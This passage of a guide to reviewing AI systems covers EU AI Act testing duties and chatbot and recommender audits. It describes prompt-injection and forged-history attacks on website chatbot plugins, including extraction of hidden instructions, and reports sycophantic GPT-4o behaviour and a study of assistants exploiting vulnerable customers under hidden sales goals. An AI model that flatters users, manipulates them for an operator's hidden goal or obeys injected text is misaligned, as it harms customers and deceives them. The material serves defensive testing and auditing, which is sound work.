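Some changes happen without the system's owner doing anything. Rescorla notes that the provider of a remotely hosted model can change its behaviour at will, so the review record should say how the team will find out about updates. The data can change too. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) gives the example of a hospital's new X-ray machine, which may produce images that look different from those the model learned from. A model's outputs can also alter the data it later receives, creating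 a feedback loop. A fixed retest date helps catch changes that nobody announced.

### When a short review is not enough

A short review can't rule out very rare failures, and the OWASP AI Exchange warns against dismissing a high-impact outcome just because testers seldom observe it. If a single failure could kill someone or do irreversible damage, the system's owner needs a fuller examination and should remove or suspend the dangerous capability until that examination is complete.

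The team may also lack access. If a supplier won't name the model it uses, provide a test account or share its logs, the reviewers can test only what they can reach, and should record the rest as untested. A lack of expertise also limits what they can test. For agents, the AI Exchange calls for people who understand both machine learning and offensive security. For assistants that search documents, it calls for people who understand search systems, because faulty permissions in the search index can leak data even if the model makes no mistake.

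The law may also require more. Banks must follow specific rules for model risk, and the largest online platforms have audit duties. In the EU, the AI Act will add technical requirements for systems it classifies as high-risk.

### The EU AI Act's requirements

Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. They must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, including those arising from interaction with people or other systems, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. Providers must state accuracy levels in the instructions for use. If a system keeps learning after release, providers must reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into its later inputs.

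Article 15's cybersecurity paragraph requires the systems to resist unauthorised outsiders who try to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, providers need measures to prevent, detect and respond to tampering with training data or pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. The article sets no maximum attack success rate or minimum number of tests. The paragraph's wording also fits a hacker better than a loan applicant who has learned what raises a score, so a team that looked only for what it describes could miss this kind of gaming.

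*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties, partly because the technical standards were late. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which, according to the National Law Review, include employment and credit assessment. This date could apply to both the recruiter's CV system and the bank's loan model. The duties apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices.

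Systems already in use before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A dated record of each configuration could help a company show whether its system has changed enough to lose the exemption.

The amendments, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces in readable form, also affect testing. If a company turns another provider's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must tell the company about known limitations and failures and give it targeted access for testing, unless the provider clearly specified that its system was not for such use. Some products that meet the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, also count as meeting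 Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, but their providers still have to deal with accuracy and robustness.

### Hiring outside testers

A company that lacks expertise can hire a testing firm, but may struggle to judge whether the firm is competent. To address this, Singapore's government announced an accreditation scheme for these firms on 18 May 2026. The Singapore Economic Development Board (2026) reported that the scheme was said to be the first in Asia and would launch by the third quarter of the year. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, runs it.

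Under the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, assessors check a firm's technical claims against guidelines such as the authority's starter kit for testing LLM applications. They also assess its track record, finances, capacity and ability to do the work it advertises. Firms pay no application or accreditation fee, and must renew their accreditation after 12 months. The scheme is for firms that test generative AI applications, so it is less useful to someone who needs a recommender or a conventional credit model tested.

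CREST, an international cybersecurity non-profit, has opened an accreditation for firms that test the security of generative AI, according to Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers*.

Accrediting a testing firm does not certify the systems it tests. The AI Verify Foundation warns that an assessment covers only an agreed set of risks at one point in time. It leaves out later updates, new kinds of risk, differences between deployments, and problems that arise when the system connects to other companies' products. The company that hires the testers still has to decide whether to accept the residual risk.

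## Reviewing a chatbot

The car dealer's chatbot is supposed to help customers, stick to the subject of cars and make sales. The intended goal might be for customers to get correct answers about models, prices and warranties, and for the dealer to sell cars on terms it is happy to honour. The bot optimises a mixture of what its developer trained it to do, which probably favours agreeable answers, and the dealer's instructions and sales targets.

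If that statement is right, the bot will sometimes agree with a customer who is mistaken, ignore its limits when somebody pushes cleverly enough, and recommend a purchase that suits the dealer better than the customer. Researchers and companies have documented all three failures in other chatbots.

### An update that made ChatGPT too agreeable

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), as well as flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

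OpenAI trains its models partly on the thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings that users give to replies. A post on the company's forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), quotes its explanation that the GPT-4o update focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A thumbs-up is only a proxy for whether a reply was useful. Someone furious with a colleague may well approve of a reply that takes their side, then regret acting on it a week later.

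OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the GPT-4o update, but users soon noticed the flattery. According to Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025), the company's main lesson was to test for behaviour and personality problems as it would for any other safety risk. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also promised to change training and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy, and to add more safeguards for honesty.

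Willison (2025) notes that the ChatGPT version of GPT-4o had received five major updates since its launch. If a business builds its chatbot on another company's model, an update to that model could make the chatbot more agreeable overnight, even if the business has not changed its own instructions.

Reviewers can test whether a chatbot goes along with customers' mistakes by asking the same question twice, once neutrally and once with a mistaken belief attached, such as that the warranty covers tyres. If the answer changes, the bot is agreeing with the customer rather than sticking to the facts. Some of the test conversations should be long enough to show how the bot responds when a customer keeps insisting.

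### Sales goals that customers can't see

The chatbot's owner can also cause harm. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied assistants that a business has given a hidden sales goal. In one example, an airline customer who is very short of money asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. With no sales goal, the model recommended the refund in all 20 samples. When the researchers told it to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher and gave the customer's lack of money as the reason.

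The researchers wrote 540 everyday decisions, each with two options, in 12 fields including health, insurance and travel. They first asked each of 15 models for its recommendation 20 times with no operator goal, and kept a decision only if the model clearly preferred one option. They then made the other option the operator's goal, so a rise in recommendations for it must have come from the instruction.

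Each customer also disclosed distress, a lack of money, little knowledge of the subject, or having nobody to ask. A matching message stated the opposite. Two language models labelled the 619,600 replies. In a sample that two human annotators also labelled, the models' agreed labels matched the annotators' agreed labels 96 per cent of the time.

Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the operator's goal. The averages for the nine open-source models show how much the wording mattered.

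| What the operator told the assistant | Replies that pushed the goal |
|---|---|
| No goal | 13.9% |
| Get the customer to choose this option | 54.1% |
| The same, but hide the goal and sound neutral | 26.2% |
| The same, and it is approved company policy | 62.5% |
| The same, with 100 points for success | 69.3% |

Jiang and colleagues counted a reply as exploitative if it used the customer's disclosure as a reason or as pressure to accept the goal. An assistant could do this to a comfortable customer too, for example by arguing that money was no object. To measure whether it targeted vulnerable people in particular, they calculated

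targeting effect = rise in exploitation for vulnerable customers − rise for the matched customers.

If a goal raises exploitation from 2 to 20 per cent of replies to people short of money, and from 1 to 9 per cent of replies to people with plenty, the effect is 18 − 8 = 10 percentage points. In the open-source models, the effect of an openly stated goal was 10.4 points for lack of money and 6.7 for distress. Customers who admitted to knowing little were exploited slightly less than those who knew a lot. Altogether, 12 of the 15 models targeted distress or money worries. In one reply, an assistant talked a customer out of a second opinion before spinal surgery and cited company policy as a reason to comply.

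The Gemini models pushed an openly stated goal in 86.5 to 91.4 per cent of replies, while GPT-6.1-sol did so in at most 2.1 per cent under any instruction. An operator can therefore reduce this risk by choosing a different model.

Outsiders who see only the conversation may struggle to prove the operator is responsible. A trained detector that read both the customer's message and the reply identified exploitative pushes with 83 per cent accuracy, on test sets where half the pushes were exploitative. But when the operator had told the assistant to hide its goal, detectors trained on open goals detected the presence of a goal only slightly better than chance. Detection improved a lot when the training data included hidden goals.

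A reviewer inside the company can read the chatbot's instructions, then ask it the same questions with the sales goal removed. The reviewer then has the awkward task of telling the people who commissioned the review that they caused the problem.

The study used invented decisions and single replies, and did not measure whether anyone would follow the advice. Every goal also conflicted with the model's own recommendation, so a dealer whose sales goal usually suits the customer would probably do less harm than these figures suggest.

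### Singapore's Starter Kit

The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) offers a test plan that a chatbot team can adapt. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published version 1.0 in January as voluntary guidance, mainly for testing before release. The kit covers five risks: inaccurate or invented answers, biased decisions, undesirable content, leaks of sensitive data, and vulnerability to adversarial prompts. It draws on the Global AI Assurance Pilot, in which over 30 companies took part in testing real applications.

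IMDA distinguishes *output testing*, which judges an application only by its answers, from *component testing*, which examines parts such as the filters, the system prompt and the document search. Component tests help explain bad answers. They can also find faults when the answer is correct, such as a search that returned irrelevant documents.

The team sets a pass mark for each relevant risk before testing, so that nobody can adjust it to fit the results. For illegal content or topics such as self-harm, IMDA wants no failures on the test set. For less serious risks, the team can compare the chatbot with human staff, a similar product or its own previous version. Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, has a default pass mark of 95 per cent safe responses, but a single failure on a high-stakes topic still needs investigation.

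IMDA recommends at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. A short review can manage that many, but a chatbot that passes 50 prompts without a failure could still have a failure rate of almost 6 per cent. IMDA underestimates how many prompts are needed to detect rare failures. It estimates that detecting a failure rate of 0.01 per cent with 99.99 per cent confidence takes roughly 10,000 prompts. If the prompts were independent, there would be a 37 per cent chance of seeing no failures in 10,000, and reaching 99.99 per cent confidence would take about 92,000.

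### False statements and who pays for them

A wrong answer can cost the operator money even if nobody attacks the chatbot. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt booked a flight with Air Canada after a grandmother's death. The airline's chatbot had suggested that passengers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after booking, but employees later told Moffatt that this wasn't allowed. These facts come from *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

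The Air Canada chatbot's answer linked the words "bereavement fares" to the correct policy, which ruled out retroactive applications, but Moffatt did not read that page, according to Mondaq's *It was my chatbot not me*. The tribunal decided that Air Canada owed its chatbot's users a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It awarded $650.88 in damages (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*).

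The law firm McMillan's *A Word of Caution* explains that it made no difference to the tribunal in Moffatt v. Air Canada whether the information came from a chatbot or an ordinary web page. Customers also did not have to check one part of the website against another, according to Business Law Today. Air Canada relied on its contract terms too, but Foster & Company's *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149 (CanLII)* reports that this defence failed because the airline never gave the tribunal the relevant sections.

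A reviewer should therefore not count a link to the right page as a sufficient control. But the Moffatt decision came from a tribunal, not a court, and leaves it unclear whether the chatbot used AI at all. Moffatt also relied on the answer in good faith. A customer who spends an hour manipulating a dealer's bot into selling a new car for a dollar would have a much weaker claim to have been misled, and the decision doesn't settle what the dealer would owe.

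### How Singapore Airlines tested its search assistant

Singapore Airlines hired the testing company Resaro to look for inaccurate answers in an assistant on its public website. The assistant uses *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which a search finds relevant passages in the airline's databases and an LLM writes an answer from them. According to Resaro's *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application*, the team considered five kinds of risk and the existing safeguards, then focused on wrong or incomplete answers because a mistake about travel requirements could cost money and damage the airline's reputation.

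The test set had 2,800 questions. About two thirds were fully synthetic, and the rest were altered versions of questions from the airline's internal tests. The alterations included misspellings and synonyms, to imitate how real customers write.

In the first stage, an LLM split each answer, and a reference answer known to be correct, into separate claims. For example, a statement that travellers need a visa and a passport valid for six months contains two claims. Another model acting as judge then compared the two lists. *Precision* is the share of the assistant's claims that the reference supports, and *recall* is the share of the reference's claims that the assistant included. A combined score, called F1, is

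F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a reference answer contains five claims and the assistant makes four, three of which match. Precision is 75 per cent, recall is 60 per cent and F1 is about 67 per cent.

That score doesn't show what went wrong, so the second stage tested the search and the writing separately. Resaro measured whether the search returned all the necessary documents, whether it also returned irrelevant ones, and whether the documents supported the claims in the answer. If the search missed the page about visas, improving the model's instructions won't help much, but if the assistant invented a rule even though the search found the page, the problem is in the writing.

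A short review could use the same method with fifty questions instead of 2,800, but would need to fix some weaknesses. The score treats all claims as equally important, so leaving out a visa requirement counts the same as leaving out the location of a lounge. Resaro suggests weighting claims by importance and running each question several times. The test also left out hostile questions, on the grounds that the assistant's safeguards already dealt with them. Resaro published its method without the assistant's scores, so the case is a useful template but not evidence that the assistant was accurate.

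### Why search permissions need their own test

Many chatbots search documents that only some users are allowed to see. Suppose a customer asks the dealer's bot about a repair, and the search returns another customer's file. The model might leave the file out of its reply, and a tester who read only the reply would see nothing wrong. But the next customer who words the question differently might receive the address in that file.

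The two parts also need different kinds of evidence. Testers have to estimate how often the model refuses, whereas a permission check fails if it lets through even one forbidden document. If the check works, the model can't reveal those documents because it never receives them.

To test a chatbot's document search, reviewers can create an account for each kind of user, plant a marked document that only one account may see, and send queries directly to the search. They then compare the identifiers of the returned documents with the list of documents each account may see. IMDA suggests marking a few records as confidential and planting made-up phrases that testers can recognise if they leak. It also advises checking whether the search returns sensitive details that the question doesn't require, such as a customer's full record for a question about opening hours.

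Reviewers test the answers afterwards. Most prompts should target specific planted records, but a few should be general, to check whether the chatbot invents private data. IMDA also counts cases where a chatbot answers a request for someone's address with a wrong one, because complying with the request suggests a higher risk.

These tests should cover every language the chatbot supports. In one of the pilot's cases, Vulcan, a security testing company, examined a manufacturer's internal chatbot and found that safeguards that worked in English could fail in Chinese. Document search made the chatbot's answers more relevant but also increased the amount of information it could leak. Vulcan recommended removing sensitive information before adding documents to the search index, and checking the access rules for each document.

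### Weaknesses in chatbot plugins

Many small businesses install a ready-made plugin that connects their website to a commercial LLM. In *When AI Meets the Web*, Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025) studied 17 such plugins. They searched an August 2024 archive of public web pages for traces of the plugins and found them on 10,417 websites. They also installed the plugins on a test site and watched the traffic between the visitor's browser and the chatbot. In a check of 200 websites, 125 had a chatbot that answered.

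An LLM doesn't remember a conversation, so the software has to supply the earlier messages each time. In eight of the plugins, used by about 8,000 websites, the visitor's browser sent this history and the plugin never checked it for changes, so a visitor could add replies that the chatbot had never written. In seven of the eight, a visitor could also add instructions that appeared to come from the website's owner. Developers train LLMs to trust the owner's instructions more than a visitor's, but this protection depends on each message being correctly labelled with who wrote it.

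Kaya and colleagues measured the effect in a simulated shop, using 11 commercial models. For each combination of model and instructions, they tried ten times to make a sales chatbot write computer code. The table gives the average success rates.

| Shop's instructions | Attack in the visitor's own message | Attack in a forged chatbot reply |
|---|---|---|
| No firm limits | 10% | 59% |
| Refuse unrelated tasks | 0% | 38% |
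| Refuse unrelated tasks, including coding | 0% | 15% |

When the instructions set no firm limits, preventing the forgery would have cut the attacks' success rate from 59 to 10 per cent. The strictest instructions alone cut it to 15 per cent, and no attack succeeded when both measures were in place. But stricter instructions didn't protect the tools that some chatbots can use. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates may be different now, but a plugin that doesn't check labels would still pass false ones to a newer model.

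Forged messages also worked on real websites. At 300 sites using the most popular plugin, asking for the chatbot's hidden instructions succeeded 1 per cent of the time, while forged messages extracted them from 219 chatbots. Owners should therefore keep passwords and confidential information out of these instructions. One plugin also sent the owner's secret key for the LLM service to every visitor's browser.

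The second problem was indirect prompt injection. Fifteen plugins could collect text from the owner's website for the chatbot to use, and they did not separate the owner's words from customers' reviews. To see how often reviews reached the chatbots, the researchers randomly chose 100 e-commerce sites that used the most popular plugin and asked their chatbots about complaints customers had already posted. Thirteen of the chatbots gave details from the reviews.

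The researchers planted nothing on these sites, so the 13 per cent measures exposure, not successful attacks. With only 100 sites, the true share could plausibly be between about 8 and 21 per cent, and other plugins might differ. The 13 per cent could also be an underestimate, because the researchers asked each chatbot at most five questions and some chatbots refused to discuss customers.

In the simulated shop, a comment planted on a water bottle's page was meant to make the chatbot promote a competitor. The attack worked about 40 per cent of the time when the software added the page's text to the owner's instructions and those instructions set no firm limits. It worked 13 per cent of the time when the software labelled the text as tool output, which models are trained to trust least. Seven of the plugins gave page text the same status as the owner's instructions.

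Kaya and colleagues propose keeping the conversation history on the server, or digitally signing each message so the plugin can detect forgeries. Text from web pages should always carry the low-trust label. They also built a tool that uses an LLM to find the parts of a page that customers wrote, so the owner can leave them out. On 30 pages from ten shops, it found the right parts with one false alarm, at about five cents a page.

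The researchers reported the forgery problem to the makers of all eight plugins in October 2024. The maker of the most popular plugin moved its message handling to the server by December. Another maker replied that some customers' workflows relied on editing messages, and added a warning to its logs instead. The researchers also told both companies about the risk from reviews, but neither had dealt with it by the time of the study. A business that uses a plugin should ask its supplier about both problems.

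### Harmful content depends on the setting

IMDA has each team define what counts as undesirable content in its own product. A travel chatbot can reasonably decline to give emotional support, but the same refusal from a mental health chatbot could do harm. Tests should include openly malicious, ambiguous and innocent requests, and some tests should continue over several turns.

The pilot's cases suggest that generic tests are a good start but miss too much. AIDX, a testing company, examined a public health chatbot run by Synapxe, Singapore's health technology agency, with about 500 standard test cases and 700 adversarial prompts. Artificial prompts weren't enough, so the testers had to include realistic patient behaviour. They also concluded that medical experts should help set the pass marks. Advai reached a similar view when it tested CheckMate, a fact-checking service on WhatsApp. Advai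 began with public benchmarks, then added 386 human-written prompts imitating the scams and doctored content that CheckMate's users encounter.

If harmful content gets through, the team can rerun the filter on it and check the score. If the score is fairly high, lowering the blocking threshold may be enough, although this will also block more innocent messages. If the score is very low, the team needs a different filter or an additional one. Public test sets can help measure excessive caution. XSTest, for example, contains 250 safe prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about making someone explode with laughter.

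### Choosing controls for each path

Filters, a common control for chatbots, do little about several of these paths. A filter for harmful language would not flag a false refund policy or a polite sales pitch.

| Attack path | Suitable controls | How to check them |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with mistaken customers | Answers based on approved documents; a less agreeable model | Ask with and without the mistaken belief |
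| Exploiting vulnerable customers | Remove or reword the sales goal; change the model | Run the same questions without the goal |
| False or binding statements | Insert prices and policies from a database; pass disputes to staff | Compare claims with a reference answer |
| Disclosing data | Permission checks in the search; remove sensitive data beforehand | Search as each kind of user |
| Harmful content | Input and output filters; a route to human help | Use harmful and harmless prompts, including long conversations |
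| Instructions in retrieved text | Leave out customers' posts; label other text as untrusted | Plant a harmless instruction in a test copy |
| Forged conversation history | Store the history on the server or sign each message | Alter a message in a test copy |

For the car dealer, the best first step is probably to stop the model from writing prices. Ordinary code could insert the current price from the dealer's database, remove any other figure from the reply, and add a note that only a signed order is binding. A customer might still persuade the bot to agree to a discount in words, such as "half price", so the testers should try that too. The note may help in a dispute, but after *Moffatt* the dealer shouldn't expect it to excuse a wrong answer that an honest customer relied on.

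## Reviewing a recommender system

A recommender's optimisation objective is often a formula that its engineers can print out, so the first step of the review is easier than for a chatbot. Showing that somebody has exploited the formula is harder, because the only trace may be a slightly different order of posts on a few million screens.

### How a feed scores a post

Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, trace what happens when somebody opens the main feed of X, formerly Twitter. The software gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, and models predict how likely this viewer is to like each one, reply to it, share it and so on. The score is a weighted sum of the predictions:

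score = (points for a like × chance of a like) + (points for a reply × chance of a reply) + …

Filters remove posts that are more than 48 hours old or look unsafe. Multipliers adjust the scores, for example by lowering them for posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow.

X published its weights in August 2026. Social Media Today lists the main ones, based on a Business Insider reporter's reading of the code. The table applies five of them, with invented probabilities, to two posts competing for the same viewer.

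| Predicted action | Points | Guide to mending a bicycle | Post insulting cyclists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 20% → 0.100 | 5% → 0.025 |
| Reply | 5 | 1% → 0.050 | 12% → 0.600 |
| Repost | 1 | 2% → 0.020 | 2% → 0.020 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 1% → 0.200 | 1% → 0.200 |
| Report | −234 | 0% → 0 | 0.1% → −0.234 |
| **Score** | | **0.370** | **0.611** |

The viewer is four times as likely to like the guide, but would see the insult first. A predicted reply earns five points whether the viewer would be grateful or furious. The order reverses only when the predicted chance of a report exceeds about 0.2 per cent, so the penalty for reports works as a control if the model predicts reports well.

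Many articles about X's ranking still rely on its outdated first code release, from 2023, in which a reply reportedly counted 27 times as much as a like. In the 2025 code that Bekavac and Mayer audited, all 30 weights had a default of zero and X set the real values elsewhere, so outsiders could see which actions might count but not how much. The August 2026 release added the weights and made the public code 10 to 15 times larger, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. People outside the company can also run some of the ranking systems.

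Even the new weights go out of date quickly. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick describes reading every release with Claude's help. By Mick's account, the penalty for a predicted tap on "not interested" changed four times between August and December, going from 43.2 points to 55.72, and the weight of a like rose to 0.708 points. A review that quotes a weight should give its date.

### Facebook's change of 2018

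In January 2018, Facebook announced that its News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", especially between friends and family. Mark Zuckerberg expected people to spend less time on the site but to find the time more valuable. Facebook was therefore not aiming to maximise time on the site, but it still needed a proxy for meaningful interaction. According to internal documents that the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021, a like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare earned five, and a substantial comment earned 30.

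Long arguments also contain substantial comments. The documents described political parties in Europe telling Facebook that they had become more negative in response to the ranking change. One party in Poland estimated that negative posts had risen from 50 to 80 per cent of its output. This self-reported figure is weak evidence of the size of the effect elsewhere, but it is unusually direct evidence that an actor learned what a ranking rewards and changed what it published. Facebook replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, which had been growing for decades.

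The weights were also easy to change. The Washington Post reported that the "angry" reaction counted as much as five likes in 2017 and for nothing from September 2020. Facebook's data scientists found that after the cut to zero, users saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and used the site as much as before. Reviewers who find a bad incentive in a formula should ask for this kind of test before accepting that removing it would harm the product too much.

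### What Twitter's users said they wanted

Researchers can check whether a feed serves its users by comparing what it shows with what users say they want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues did this with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023, in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person. At the same moment, the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which feed each tweet came from.

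The chronological feed shows only posts from accounts people chose to follow, so comparing the ranked feed with it helps separate the effect of the ranking from the effect of those choices. The table gives differences in units of standard deviation, a measure of how much the ratings vary.

| Outcome | Engagement ranking compared with newest first |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
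| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of political opponents after reading | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Twitter had found in its own experiments that people spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking. The ranking was clearly better by that proxy, but users barely preferred its tweets overall and liked its political tweets less.

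Ranking by what people say they want also relies on a proxy, and reviewers should write down the gap between that proxy and the intended goal. Milli and colleagues simulated this kind of ranking by keeping the ten tweets that each person rated highest out of about twenty. The selected tweets were less angry and less partisan, but mainly because fewer came from political opponents. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets greatly reduced the hostility without showing people more from their own side.

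The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users overall, and the study measured reactions to single tweets at one point in time. It also describes a version of the ranking that no longer exists. But more recent evidence is consistent with its findings. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) summarises a study in which 715 X users answered a questionnaire about 19 basic values. X's ranking was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that matched them.

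### Four ways to push an item up the ranking

Actors who want more exposure can fake the audience, organise a real one, shape the content, or write for the model that reads it.

*False accounts and ratings* work because many recommenders predict what a person will like from what people with similar histories liked. If fake accounts rate popular items much as ordinary people do, and all praise the same product, the recommender may treat them as similar to thousands of real customers and suggest the product to those customers. Fake accounts can also bury a rival product with low ratings.

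In *coordinated engagement*, the accounts may belong to real people who agree to comment on one another's posts, so an identity check won't flag them. A group can also try to suppress a post by reporting it together. Social Media Today reports that X's penalties for reports and blocks now mainly affect what the person who reported or blocked sees, which should make this less effective. Reviewers would still want to know whether the model learns from one group's reports to predict that other people would report the post too.

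*Content made to suit the signal* includes the padded video and the Polish party's negative posts. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* warned that publishing a ranking formula could help people game it, and X now seems to be addressing that problem. Mick reports that X labels posts written to bait replies, shares or clicks. According to X's published description, the label removes the points a post would get for predicted replies. One switch is missing from the public code, so Mick could not confirm that X has turned this on.

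The newest path is *text aimed at recommenders built on language models*. A shopping agent may read hundreds of reviews before it ranks products, and anyone who can post a review can influence what it reads. In *ANTIDOTE*, Hou, Geng and colleagues (2026) added a sentence of generic praise to existing reviews of the product that a model ranked last. The more reviews they altered, the higher the product ranked, though the praise contained no new facts about it. Unlike indirect prompt injection, the praise also contained no instructions, so a filter that looks for instructions would not catch it.

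### The streaming-fraud case

Streaming services pay royalties according to plays, and Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, collected them by using bots to play songs that hardly anyone heard. On 19 March 2026 he pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud, which carries up to five years in prison, and agreed to forfeit more than $8 million. Music Business Worldwide's *Streaming fraud man who pocketed $8m* reports that others have described the case as the first US criminal prosecution for AI-assisted streaming fraud. The judge set sentencing for 29 July.

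Prosecutors said the scheme needed AI because a streaming service would notice an enormous number of plays for one song. Smith used AI to generate hundreds of thousands of songs and spread the plays among them, according to The Washington Times (2026).

Wieduwilt (2026), in *Musician pleads guilty to $8M AI streaming fraud*, reports 1,040 bot accounts and 661,440 fake plays a day. Spread over 200,000 songs, that would be only three or four plays per song per day, which would not look suspicious. But each account would average 636 plays a day, or one song about every two and a quarter minutes, day and night. A streaming service that checked only for unusual songs could therefore miss the fraud, and would have a much better chance of catching it by checking for unusual accounts. Wieduwilt reports that the Mechanical Licensing Collective, which distributes royalties to songwriters in the US,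 flagged the fraud in early 2023 and that the streaming platforms did not.

Smith wanted royalties, and the reports do not describe the songs being recommended more often. But a recommender that counts plays as a sign of interest would have received the same false data. Reviewers should therefore ask which other systems use a signal, and whether any of them uses it to pay out money.

### Why one output proves little

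A single reply in which a chatbot reveals a customer's address is a finding, but a screenshot of an unpleasant post at the top of somebody's feed usually isn't, because the order of posts depends on the person, the time and what else was available. Bekavac and Mayer also found that X can give different settings to different experimental groups and add random noise to its weights, so the post might not appear in somebody else's feed a minute later. One screenshot can be enough in some cases, such as illegal material that the system should never show to anyone, but evidence of manipulation has to be a change across many users.

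Researchers commonly use two measures. *Prediction shift* is the average change in the score or rating that the system predicts for an item after an attack:

prediction shift = average of (predicted rating after − predicted rating before), over all the users tested.

*Hit ratio* is the share of users whose top N recommendations include a given item. If a product appears in the top ten for 12 of 1,000 test users before an attack and 85 afterwards, its hit ratio at ten rises from 1.2 to 8.5 per cent.

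Prediction shift and hit ratio can rank attacks differently. Suppose a product needs a predicted rating of 4.5 to enter every user's top ten. An attack that raises its rating from 2.0 to 2.8 has a prediction shift of 0.8, but nobody sees the product. Raising the rating from 4.4 to 4.6 is a shift of only 0.2, but it takes the hit ratio from zero to 100 per cent. For a short review, hit ratio usually measures the harm more directly, while prediction shift can reveal an attack that is nearly strong enough to matter.

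For both measures, the team should run the same test without the attack as a comparison, because an item's rank can also rise when it goes on sale or appears in the news.

### Tests with simulated accounts, donated data and experiments

*Simulated accounts*, which researchers call sock puppets, let testers control what a user does. Testers create several accounts with the same settings, change one behavior in some of them, and compare the feeds. At least two accounts should behave identically, to show how much feeds vary when behavior doesn't. If identical accounts differ in 40 posts out of 100, a difference of 42 between an account that watched padded videos and one that didn't is no evidence that the videos changed the feed. When estimating uncertainty, testers should treat each account, rather than each post, as one observation, because all the posts in a feed depend on the same history.

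Simulated users don't get bored, follow their friends or come back a year later, and a platform may detect them and treat them differently. *Donated data* avoids these problems because real people share what the system showed them, as the participants in the Twitter study did. But people willing to install a researcher's browser extension may not be typical users, and their feeds contain information about other people.

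In a *controlled experiment*, researchers randomly assign people or items to different versions. Nature Asia's *X’s algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026) describes a study of nearly 5,000 X users in which turning on the algorithmic feed seemed to make political opinions more conservative. The effect persisted after users went back to a chronological feed. Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram, which Milli and colleagues cite, found no significant effect over up to three months on how hostile users felt towards political opponents. The studies don't contradict each other, because they covered different platforms, outcomes and years, but they show that a result from one recommender may not hold for another.

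An experiment is often the easiest of the three for the company that owns a recommender. The video app's team could test its statement about padding by showing random groups of consenting viewers either a short or a padded version of the same tip, then asking whether they were glad they had watched it. The team should try fake ratings only on a copy of the system.

Outsiders have more preparation to do. The Eticas Foundation's *Adversarial Algorithmic Auditing Guide* is for people who examine a system without its owner's cooperation. It tells them to check early whether they can observe any of the inputs or outputs, whether they can reach the people affected, and what the law and the platform's terms allow. The aim of such an audit is to find particular harms, press the developers to deal with them, and help regulators and the public ask better questions. The foundation doesn't expect it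 to conclusively assess the whole system.

### What an outsider cannot see

Tests of a feed's output can show that something happens without showing why. Source code should help explain it, and Bekavac and Mayer studied how much it does, using the code X released in 2025. Because the release had roughly 615,000 lines, they started from the finished timeline and traced each decision back to the code and data behind it. They recorded a dead end wherever running code depended on something X had not released.

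The reviewers found 13 components missing from the code, including the ranking models, the production weights, the process for choosing "evergreen" posts, and the prompts that X gave its language model, Grok. For example, the code showed filters that could remove posts Grok had labelled as spam, but not what Grok counted as spam. Outsiders therefore could not check whether the label disproportionately affected posts expressing certain political views.

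Their method also guards against mistaking leftover code for part of the current system, which reviewers could do with any old codebase. The release still contained parts of the 2023 system that read 36 settings no longer defined anywhere, so these looked like 36 more secrets. Bekavac and Mayer checked which code the current feed could reach and found that none of it used those settings.

X closed some of the gaps when it published its weights in August, but others are harder to close. heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* noted that an earlier release, in January 2026, left out which user interactions X had used to train the ranking model and from what period. Outsiders also cannot confirm that X runs the published code. An internal team can look at the production settings, which is a strong reason to include someone with that access in the review.

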